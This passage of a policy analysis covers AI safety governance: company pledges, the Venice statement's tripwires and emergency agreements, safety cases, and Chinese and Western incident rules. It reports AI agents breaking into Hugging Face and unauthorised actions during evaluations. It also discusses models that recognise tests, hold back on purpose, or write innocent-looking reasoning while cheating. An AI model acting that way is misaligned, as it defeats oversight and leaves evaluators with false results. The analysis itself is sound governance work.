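The New York Times reported a case of this kind at OpenAI on the day of the accord. According to Duball's summary, the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing of models, and staff worries about cybersecurity went unheeded months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If that account is right, the people who knew the most warned of the danger, but the people with the power to act had other priorities. An internal team of the kind the accord requires could also be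 ignored. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but its members are directors of a company that is racing its competitors.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" would reduce the harm. "Only" is probably too strong, since OpenAI restricted Astra without a court order. But he is right that the accord does not change the race dynamics.

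Independent scoring in 2025 gives some idea of how well companies keep voluntary promises:

- Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the promises that President Biden had obtained from them. The White House (2024) had called these promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". On average, the companies earned only slightly more than half of the available points. Most scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft.
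- Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the documents that twelve companies published after Seoul. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave seven companies school grades in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic had the best grade, a C+, and the two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, both failed.

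These scores are based largely on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good security could score zero. The graders also chose demanding criteria, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company broke 65 percent of its promises. But companies knew that outsiders would read these frameworks and had good reason to make them look good, so it is hard to believe that their practice was generally much better than the documents.

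The Associated Press reports that in 2026 the American testing centre stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and that by August members of Congress were asking why. The public therefore depends more on the companies' own accounts, just as the accord gives those accounts a larger role.

### What Washington and Beijing want from company pledges

Washington favours self-certification because it offers an answer to public alarm without slowing American companies down. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord required no vote in Congress. Unlike the audits that the scientists proposed in Beijing, it also gives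 no foreign government or international body a say over an American model.

When companies certify themselves, the government has to take their word for a great deal. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a critical report, makes this point about both the accord and the new dialogue with China. An American official who assures Beijing that a model is safe may be repeating what the developer said.

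In China, company pledges supplement state control. Developers already answer to regulators before they can offer a chatbot to the public, so their pledges matter less. The Future of Life Institute gave this as one reason to read Chinese companies' failing grades in its index with caution, since the index rewards self-governance and disclosure.

One of the main uses of pledges for Beijing seems to be letting companies and laboratories try out rules for dangers that binding regulation does not yet cover in detail. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework, with its lines for biological and chemical risks, in July 2025. Two months later, TC260 added the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons to its own framework. The timing fits a common Chinese pattern in which officials watch an experiment before they write a standard, though it does not prove that the first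 framework led to the change in the second.

Company pledges also give China a presence in international agreements with little commitment from its government. Zhipu signed the companies' commitments in Seoul, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' plan for shared thresholds. Zhipu agreed to limits that it would set and judge itself, so its signature is poor evidence that Beijing would let anyone else do so.

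## Emergency preparedness agreements in the Venice statement

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists had five red lines but only a rough idea of how to enforce them. They turned to enforcement at their third dialogue, in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, describes their work on ways to stop developers from crossing the lines.

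Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who took part, told the New York Times that nobody had a plan for reining in a dangerous system. In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Pioneers Call For Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, she asked "who are you going to call?" if a model started to improve itself six months from then. Governments had begun to set up offices that might respond to such an emergency. IDAIS credits the first two AI summits with the creation of national safety institutes, and the Venice statement assigns most of the tasks to national authorities of this kind.

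The signatories made three proposals:

1. States should conclude emergency preparedness agreements, in which their AI safety authorities commit to registering models, disclosing information, setting tripwires, reporting incidents and writing contingency plans.
2. Developers should have to present a safety case before they deploy a model above a certain level of capability.
3. Governments and philanthropists should pay for independent research into AI safety and into ways of checking what developers and other states claim.

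On the second day they presented the statement to policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, according to IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

### What the five measures require

The statement names the five preparedness measures but barely explains them. This is the most natural reading:

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
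| Registration | Developers, once their state has passed a law | Tell the national authority that an advanced model exists |
| Disclosure | Developers, and perhaps authorities too | Hand over information about the model |
| Tripwires | The authorities, then whoever the agreement names | Agree on a condition in advance, and act when a model meets it |
| Incident reporting | Developers and authorities | Report serious failures and misuse |
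| Contingency plans | The authorities of all member states | Settle beforehand who does what in an emergency |

The Venice statement proposes that each state first set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. An international body would convene them and "ensure" that every state adopts at least registration, disclosure and tripwires.

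The body would also help the authorities audit safety regulations across countries. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting, prints a version of the statement with the phrase "eventual auditing", which suggests that audits could wait. Penalties could also come later. In Beijing, the scientists had made access to world markets depend on passing an audit, but in Venice they mentioned this only as an example of pressure that states might apply over time.

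The scientists gave no figure for any tripwire, no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for a state that conceals one. They did not say which states would have to join before the agreement took effect, or whether it would make sense without China or the United States. Al-Sibai noted in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment* that they also left open whether the new body would belong to the United Nations.

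The Venice statement doesn't specify penalties for the body it proposes to enforce or numerical thresholds for its tripwires. Some of this is reasonable, since scientists at a three-day meeting can't settle the terms of a treaty. But it is hard to see how the body would "ensure" anything without penalties, and a tripwire isn't in place until its threshold is set.

### The invented case with a tripwire

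Suppose China, the United States and other states have signed such an agreement, and their shared tripwire for weapons uplift is a gain of 20 percentage points. The developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco registered its model when training began, and its testers now measure a gain of 25 points.

The company has to tell its national authority that day. The contingency plan names the official in charge, who requests the full study, has a testing institute repeat it and checks that the model's weights are secure against theft. If national law allows it, the official also pauses the release. The plan might include a warning to companies that make DNA to order, so that they screen their customers more carefully. The authority then tells its counterparts abroad that such a model exists, but doesn't have to send them the model or the test questions.

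Telling other authorities could give the company less reason to fear losing customers to a rival while it waits for better safeguards. If a competitor with a similar model is in another member state, the authority there will know what to look for and can test that model too. Companies that certify themselves cannot arrange this, because none of them can make a competitor wait.

The tripwire works only if somebody runs the test. A company that expects an awkward result could skip the uplift study, or design one in which the model is bound to do badly. The scientists did want states to make regular testing compulsory, but they put that duty under their second proposal, on safety cases. States that adopted only the preparedness agreement would have a tripwire but no requirement to run the tests that could trigger it.

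The statement also does not specify what an authority must do once the tripwire is triggered. The authority could record the 25 points, inform everyone on its list and let the company release the model in three weeks as planned.

### What happened with nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments have already promised to warn each other about two other dangers. One is nuclear accidents. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By late September, states had agreed on a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention on helping each other when one happens. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says both were responses to Chernobyl.

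Five months is extremely fast for a treaty, and the Soviet Union signed it. But the terms were easy to accept. A state must give notice "forthwith", with no deadline in hours, and only if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. A near miss that stays inside the plant doesn't count. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

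Despite the convention, governments do not always report radioactive releases. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants had had an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility.

The nuclear conventions have been more useful when a state wants other countries to know what is happening at its nuclear sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, credits their framework with all of his agency's work to keep other countries informed about Ukraine's nuclear sites during the war.

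The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, are stricter about timing. States revised them in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS epidemic. A government now has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event that may become an international emergency. The 24 hours begin once officials have assessed the event, so a government can still delay notification by assessing it slowly.

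Unlike the nuclear convention, the regulations also let the WHO act when a government has not reported an event. It can ask the government to confirm press reports and other unofficial information, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO's office in China learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked Beijing about them on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January. China faced no penalty for the delay because the regulations contain none.

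An AI agreement could give a body the same right to ask questions that the WHO has, but the body would first need evidence of a problem. In all of these cases, outsiders found evidence in the air or on a public website that the government had not given them. A bad test result inside a laboratory leaves no such evidence. A system that breaks into other people's computers is easier to notice because the victims may see it, but by then it has already crossed a red line.

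The other problem is that the Venice signatories were asking for an agreement before a major AI accident had happened. Governments wrote the nuclear convention after Chernobyl and tightened the health rules after SARS, when the danger was no longer speculative.

### China's emergency planning

China has since done more than most countries to put AI into its general emergency system. In February 2025 it issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing one from 2005. The full text, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), lists AI safety among the things officials must monitor, along with epidemics, food safety and unusual movements in financial markets.

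AI's inclusion on that list is less significant than it seems, because the plan separately lists the emergencies it covers, and AI is not among them. The closest entry is accidents involving cybersecurity, data security or information security, for which the country's internet regulator coordinates the response.

If officials did treat an AI incident as an emergency, they could issue warnings on a scale from blue to red and, where the law allows, order businesses to stop operating before any disaster has happened. An organisation at the centre of an emergency must act at once and report truthfully to the local authorities. Local officials may not delay, falsify or suppress reports to their superiors. Under the plan, officials should decisively raise the level of response to extreme events that were very unlikely. The plan does not mention informing foreign governments.

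Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That may overstate their concern. China's five-year plan of March 2026 uses very similar words, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that the plan's only concrete examples of AI risk were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

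The rules for companies are also mostly about familiar dangers. TC260, the standards committee, published guidelines on AI emergency response in September 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they cover harmful content, leaks or corruption of data, and attacks on AI systems. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, with large-scale misinformation that threatens national security in the highest level and a mass leak of sensitive personal data in the second highest. AI providers should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems in real time and, if necessary, suspend a service. They must notify regulators of significant incidents.

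The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not refer to loss of control or to other dangerous kinds of misuse. In the invented case, the developer in Hangzhou would therefore find no category that covers an alarming result from a pre-release uplift study. Officials who heard about the result could still use their general powers, but the guidelines give the company no clear reason to tell them.

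Concordia AI expects that the response teams and reporting lines could later be used for more extreme risks. This seems plausible, because a company that has practised shutting down a service over a data leak will be quicker to shut one down for another reason. China's internet emergency response centre is also already involved in AI policy. It published the AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with TC260, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

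It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the Venice statement. Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in writing their policies, but as one of the conveners he had an obvious interest in thinking so. There is some independent evidence that Chinese experts read the statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that researchers at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, quoted warnings from the Venice meeting in a commentary on TC260's framework. But China had a large emergency system long before it had an AI policy, and its officials could easily have thought of adding AI to a list of hazards themselves.

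### Emergency provisions in the West

Western governments have spread their provisions across several laws and strategies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and California's SB 53 combines incident reports with mandatory safety frameworks. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* points out that neither law settles whether a report should automatically lead to action by a regulator or simply be filed. Under the Venice proposal, a report would serve as a tripwire only if it automatically led to action.

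These laws also define incidents mainly by the harm done. In the AI Act, a serious incident means a death, serious damage to health or property, a breach of fundamental rights or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers severe harm that a model causes or enables, such as by helping someone create a weapon of mass destruction. The San Francisco developer's volunteers only planned a harmless procedure, so the developer's result would probably not be an incident under either definition. It would fit the OECD's wider term "AI hazard", which covers circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm, but the OECD cannot require companies to report anything.

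The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommends a more modest arrangement, in which a trusted intermediary collects reports from companies and government agencies and passes them on without names. Cybersecurity already has centres that do this. Companies would be more willing to admit a near miss if the report could not lead to a lawsuit. But an authority would not know from an anonymous warning which release to stop.

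Europe's weaknesses in emergency planning extend well beyond AI. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025), written for a strategy covering all kinds of emergencies, acknowledges that the EU's crisis management is mostly reactive and that its tools are split among institutions and agencies.

### The proposals of the 2025 Athens Roundtable

The most detailed Western proposals came from a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and law, held in London on 4 December 2025. Thirty-six people from twelve countries took part, including staff from testing institutes and leading AI companies. The Future Society notes that its recommendations had support among the participants but were not a consensus.

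The participants' main complaint was that many organisations have plans for AI incidents but do not rehearse them regularly. Staff may never have practised the plan, or may have trained so long ago that the technology has since changed. Nuclear plants and airlines, by contrast, have to rehearse for emergencies routinely. The Future Society therefore recommends that developers be required to demonstrate that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system, and that regulators organise exercises with companies to find out where the plans fail.

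It also proposes that legislators give governments emergency powers over AI, with explicit thresholds for activating them, a named leader and enough resources. This would fill the largest gap in the Venice text, which has tripwires but obliges nobody to respond to them. Explicit thresholds would also let a court check whether the government was entitled to use its powers. Without that check, a government that can take control of an AI company whenever it sees an emergency might be tempted to declare one too often.

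The Future Society recommends that AI companies adopt circuit breakers, which stock exchanges use to halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. An AI company could similarly program its service to stop when a measured risk passes a limit, without waiting for people to meet. This suits a model that runs on its developer's own servers and starts, for example, probing other networks, but it would not stop copies that other people had downloaded.

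Some participants in London disagreed, arguing that governments should build capacity step by step in response to actual incidents, because duties based on imagined disasters are speculative, expensive and easy to attack as "overreach". Others replied that some harms cannot be undone. This reply seems stronger for the two red lines that recur in both Chinese and Western texts, since a first incident could be an escaped system or a released pathogen. The gradual approach makes more sense for the lesser incidents that fill most databases. As a compromise, The Future Society proposes requiring reports of severe incidents and leaving near misses to voluntary channels. The company could then choose whether to report the 25-point result.

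No international body of the kind imagined in Venice existed by the autumn of 2026. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, called in a letter for one that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports two objections to the alarm behind the letter. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient for rogue AI systems, and the researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, regards the recent incidents as mainly engineering failures. Incident reports could still be useful if LeCun is right, because engineers in other industries learn a great deal from reports of each other's failures.

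### Why Beijing and Washington might accept it

China and the United States could carry out most of the Venice proposal without letting foreign inspectors into AI laboratories. Each government would keep its own register, run its own contingency plan and write its own messages to the other. Inspectors would need access to staff, data centres and possibly the models themselves, and each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. In a one-page notice, a government can warn the other that a model gives novices dangerous help, without revealing how the developer trained it.

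A system that escaped in one country could reach networks in the other very quickly, so each government also has a selfish reason to want a warning, and it is most likely to get one by promising the same in return.

Giving notice still has drawbacks. It reveals how far a developer has got, which a government racing a rival may prefer to hide. It also amounts to admitting that a national champion has built something dangerous, which the rival could use against the company in other markets.

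Washington would find the international body the hardest part to accept. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He might tolerate an office that only forwards messages, but the Venice body would make sure states adopt certain measures and might one day audit them, which is much closer to what he rejected. Beijing would probably object later, when audits began, because it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The two governments could also exchange warnings directly, without the body.

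Neither arrangement would help against a government that keeps quiet or a secret military project that is not on a register. Nor would either stop a government from informing the others and then permitting a dangerous release. Even an honest warning may come too late. Notice within 24 hours is quick for an epidemic, but by then an AI system that had started copying itself could be on machines in many countries.

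## Safety cases: the developer's proof and who judges it

The scientists' second proposal in Venice, the safety case, puts most of the work on the developer, which would have to convince someone else that its safety argument holds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each case to deployment "in a given context", and the context matters a lot for AI. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out, deployment can mean publishing a model's weights or giving customers access only through the company's servers. Safeguards that work on those servers may be useless once strangers have the weights and can remove the safeguards.

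A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose the developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco claims that its new model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Nobody can check such a broad claim directly, so the company divides it into smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safeguards block almost all dangerous requests | Hired attackers tried to get past them and failed | The hired attackers were as skilled and persistent as real ones |
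| The company would notice anyone who did get past them | Staff planted fake dangerous conversations, and the monitoring system flagged them | Real attackers would write in a similar way |
| Nobody can steal the model and strip out the safeguards | Outside specialists failed to break into the servers | The specialists tried the methods that a foreign intelligence service would use |

A reviewer could accept everything in the middle column and still reject the case, because the arguments in the right column are much harder to support.

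The main difference from passing a test is that a developer making a safety case has to explain why its tests were good enough. When an authority sets a test, it chooses the questions and the pass mark, and a developer that passes has done its duty even if the questions missed something. If the company's volunteers had gained 15 percentage points instead of 25, the model would have passed under the threshold of 20. With a safety case, a reviewer could still ask whether trained chemists would have gained more, or whether the volunteers had enough time to learn how to use the model. The drawback is that two competent reviewers may disagree about the same safety case, whereas they would agree on a test score.

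### Piper Alpha

Safety cases became well known through the Piper Alpha accident in the North Sea. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the oil platform restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded, and 167 men died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found such visits too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

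Until then, the British government had mostly written detailed rules about equipment and sent officials to check that operators followed them. Cullen recommended in 1990 that each platform's operator be required to show that it had found the major hazards and brought them under control. Regulations followed in 1992. The operator writes the safety case, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assesses it, and running a platform without an accepted case is a crime.

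British waters have not had an oil disaster on that scale since. Safety cases are probably only part of the reason, because the industry also changed its equipment and training. The government also moved offshore safety to the HSE from the energy ministry, which was promoting oil production at the time. Anyone copying the system for AI would have to decide whether the reviewers can work for a ministry that also wants its country to win the AI race.

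### What the scientists asked for in Venice and Shanghai

The Venice statement calls its version a safety assurance framework. Above the early-warning thresholds, the developer must go beyond limited testing and submit a "high-confidence" safety case, which two published versions of the statement define differently. AGORA's unofficial copy of the text IDAIS adopted defines it as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community". In the version Gardels prints, the developer shows that its design achieves "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". A company that could not put reliable numbers on its risks would prefer the second definition.

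In both versions, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The state requires regular tests for dangerous capabilities. Independent auditors check the developer's claims before deployment, with access to its staff, systems and records.
2. If the model exceeds an early-warning threshold, the developer writes a safety case. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case also covers the company's own incentives, such as whether managers lose money by delaying a release.
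3. Independent experts decide whether to approve the case before any further training or deployment.
4. After release, the developer monitors how the model behaves. Automatic checks confirm that the assumptions in the case still hold, and shut the model down if someone uses it in a setting that the case does not cover.

The third step, expert approval, does the most to separate this framework from self-certification, but it is optional. The statement says states "could" require it and does not specify who would choose the experts. A state that left it out would still have audits, but a company could proceed even if its safety case had convinced nobody outside the company. Applying the step to training is sensible, since a dangerous model can escape or be stolen before its developer releases it.

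The scientists also wanted states to recognise each other's frameworks, which would spare a developer from proving the same thing in every country.

They returned to the subject at their fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, which focused on AI systems that deceive people. IDAIS summarises three demands. Developers should have to evaluate their models rigorously, attack them to find weaknesses and monitor them before and after deployment. The international community should set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should also develop systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards.

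The Beijing red lines mostly ruled out abilities, whereas the Shanghai ones concerned behaviour. Behaviour is easier to verify, because an auditor can see from computer logs whether a system copied itself, but only after it has done so. Verifiable red lines therefore also need something like a safety case, in which the developer argues beforehand that the system will not take the forbidden action.

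Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found much of the Shanghai statement familiar from earlier ones. The new part was the signatories' view that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Two of the signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members made the Chinese safety commitments of 2024. People close to China's voluntary scheme were thus willing to endorse a compulsory one. The updated commitments, published days later, were still voluntary. They mention assessing misuse in high-risk situations but, as Concordia AI notes, do not define the frontier risks that companies should prevent.

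### How much evidence a number needs

To see what a quantitative safety case involves, suppose that the developer expects 50 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a biological attack. Suppose also that 2 percent of them get past the safeguards, and that 1 percent of those succeed because of the model. The expected number of disasters is

50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year,

or one in a hundred years on average. All of these figures are invented.

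If the authority will accept at most 0.001 a year, and the company can improve only its safeguards, no more than 0.2 percent of attempts may get past them. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the company needs about 1,500 independent trials in which no attempt gets past the safeguards. If the true rate were 0.2 percent, the chance that all 1,500 would fail is 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or just under 5 percent. If one attempt does get past, the company needs about 2,400 trials in total to make the same claim.

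If each trial takes an expert one working day, a hundred experts could finish 1,500 trials in exactly the three weeks the developer has left before release, which would be expensive but not absurd.

The calculation also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each of the 1,500 trials is a single conversation, but a real attacker can start a hundred conversations, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once is about 18 percent, assuming the conversations are independent. The expected number of disasters rises to 0.09 a year, nine times what it was before the company improved its safeguards. Each trial must therefore simulate a whole campaign by a determined attacker, which may take much longer than a day.

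Red-teaming cannot establish the last figure, the 1 percent, because it depends on how many people who get dangerous advice could act on it. The company can only ask specialists to guess. If they say 1 percent and the truth is 10 percent, the risk is ten times higher than the company calculated. The calculation is still more useful to a reviewer than a statement that "the risk is low", because it shows which guess to question.

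### Attacks that nobody tried

The 1,500 trials test the safeguards only against methods the testers thought of. If someone posts a new trick online and half of all attempts then get past the safeguards, the expected number of disasters rises to 0.25 a year, or one every four years.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the company can watch for new tricks and fix them. If the trick works for only one week of the year, the expected number falls sharply, to about 0.006, but this is still nearly six times the authority's limit. The company would need a faster fix or a larger margin of safety from the start. It also cannot fix the model once the weights are public.

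A safety case should therefore expire when its assumptions fail. OpenAI's guidelines for its own training runs include such a rule. If anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI must carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run, according to 卜 (Bu) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### Models that recognise a test

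Unlike an oil platform, an AI model might behave better when it is being inspected, and then all 1,500 trials could come out well only because the model was being tested. A model that recognised an uplift study could also hold back, so that the volunteers gained 5 points instead of 25. More trials would not help, because they would all contain the same error.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends that developers track how often their models recognise tests, and that developers set limits at which work has to stop. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI wants to keep this reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score a model during training. If the graders could see it, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating.

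These are useful precautions, but a model might notice a test without writing that down, so it seems best not to rely on testing alone. A safety case can also include evidence from real use and from barriers that work whatever the model intends, such as cutting its training computers off from the internet. Tests are still useful. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's report of 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber evaluations. Those models misbehaved while testers were watching, though we can't tell from this how many others behaved well only because they were being watched.

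### Assessors whom the developer pays

In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the Nimrod, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had treated the job as paperwork because everybody assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He also blamed QinetiQ for approving work it had not properly checked.

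AI developers have a release at stake, so they are at least as likely to make this mistake. An outside assessor who rejects a developer's case may not be hired for the next one, and the auditors under the White House accord will face the same risk.

One remedy is for the authority to choose the assessor and charge the developer for the work. The HSE charges oil companies for the hours its staff spend on their safety cases, but the companies can't replace an inspector they dislike. The developer's payment therefore distorts the assessment less when someone else chooses the assessor. Another remedy is to assign someone to argue against the safety case. OpenAI's guidelines require a second employee to write a dissenting report on the flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. This could catch an honest mistake, but it is less likely to stop a release that the whole company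 wants, since the dissenter and the team have the same employer.

### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, two months after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

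A safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. If nobody responds in time to a priority alarm, training stops automatically. A group of senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, reviews each case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

A veto for each reviewer is stricter than a majority vote, so OpenAI has gone further here than the accord it signed a day later. Its guidelines also place the review earlier than most company frameworks do. But they cover only this kind of training, and The Indian Express notes that OpenAI explicitly left out deployment. The developer that plans to release its model in three weeks could follow all the guidelines and still have no safety case for the release.

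OpenAI filled part of this gap on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The reviewers and overseers all belong to OpenAI or the foundation.

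Later that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for norms shared by all leading developers, including norms for attacking each other's reasoning in safety cases before anyone relies on it. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he was backing Pachocki's proposal for common limits, which no developer would cross until it could better understand and monitor its models. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

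Like the Venice framework, OpenAI's proposal has thresholds and a burden of proof, but it has no authority to receive the proof. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. To measure whether a threshold has been reached, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Pachocki admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company would therefore report for itself whether it had reached the point where it owed a safety case.

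### The European code and a Chinese objection

Parts of a safety case have already entered European regulation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer that signs has to send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. The report must also describe the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, which is very close to the Venice idea of a case that lapses when its assumptions fail. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law.

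Chinese experts have also argued for proof of safety, but some distrust the Western vocabulary. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in August 2026 that terms such as "safety case" had "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". Dong's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected institutions. American companies and institutions wrote most of the standards for judging it, and Dong thinks access followed political alliances more closely than safety records.

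Some of this is unfair. A company that fears its model could help hackers has good reason to start with a few customers it trusts. But Dong is right that a foreigner cannot easily tell caution from protectionism if the developer judges its own case. An American assessing a Chinese model would have the same difficulty. Dong concedes this, writing that even a sincere safety pledge offers Washington little reassurance without outside verification.

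Dong proposes building the means of verification without waiting for trust, as the Cold War powers did with satellites and seismic monitoring. Third parties would run tests that others can repeat. AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptographic proofs could show an outsider that an event took place without revealing the model's weights. Chinese, American and other scientists would jointly decide what evidence a developer needs before deployment. Checks would continue after deployment because models change quickly and may detect when they are being tested.

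A signatory of the Venice statement could agree with nearly all of this, apart from the complaint about industrial policy. Dong is a scholar and was not announcing government policy. Still, the Global AI Governance Action Plan from the July 2025 Shanghai conference called for shared platforms whose safety tests countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI cautions that nobody had named an agency to carry out the plan.

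### Who could reject a safety case today

No authority in China or the West yet has a power like the HSE's to keep an advanced model off the market because it finds the developer's safety case unconvincing.

China's internet regulator comes closest to having the power to block a release, because it can refuse to accept the filing for a public service. But the filing deals mainly with training data and harmful content, and the company does not have to argue that its model stays below the red lines on weapons uplift or autonomous replication. The EU's AI Office receives something like a safety case, but a developer does not need its approval before putting a model on sale, so the office would have to use its powers afterwards. The British and American testing institutes cannot forbid a release.

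Each jurisdiction therefore lacks something different, and China's gap may be the easiest to fill, at least formally. China could add a safety case to the documents it already requires, without creating a new power or admitting foreign inspectors. The EU would need to change its law to make approval a condition of sale. The United States would have to create a power that the current administration does not want, although the boards and auditors under the White House accord could start asking for safety cases now.

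Any of these authorities would also need people who can judge whether a safety case is sound. According to Tsinghua University, the IDAIS scientists' 2026 London declaration called on states to build robust evaluation capacities. A regulator without its own experts would have to trust the developer's experts or borrow some from a competitor.

If the developer with the 25-point result is in Hangzhou, officials could hold up its filing for some other reason while they investigated. In San Francisco, only the company's own reviewers and directors can stop the release because its safety case is weak.

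## China's filing and supervision of AI services

Officials can hold up the Hangzhou developer's model only if the company has to file it, which depends on who will use it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public there.

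### What a provider does before launch

The Measures are strictest about services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot that anybody can use is very likely to count. Its provider goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company assesses the service's security, or hires a specialist to do so. The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and its refusals.
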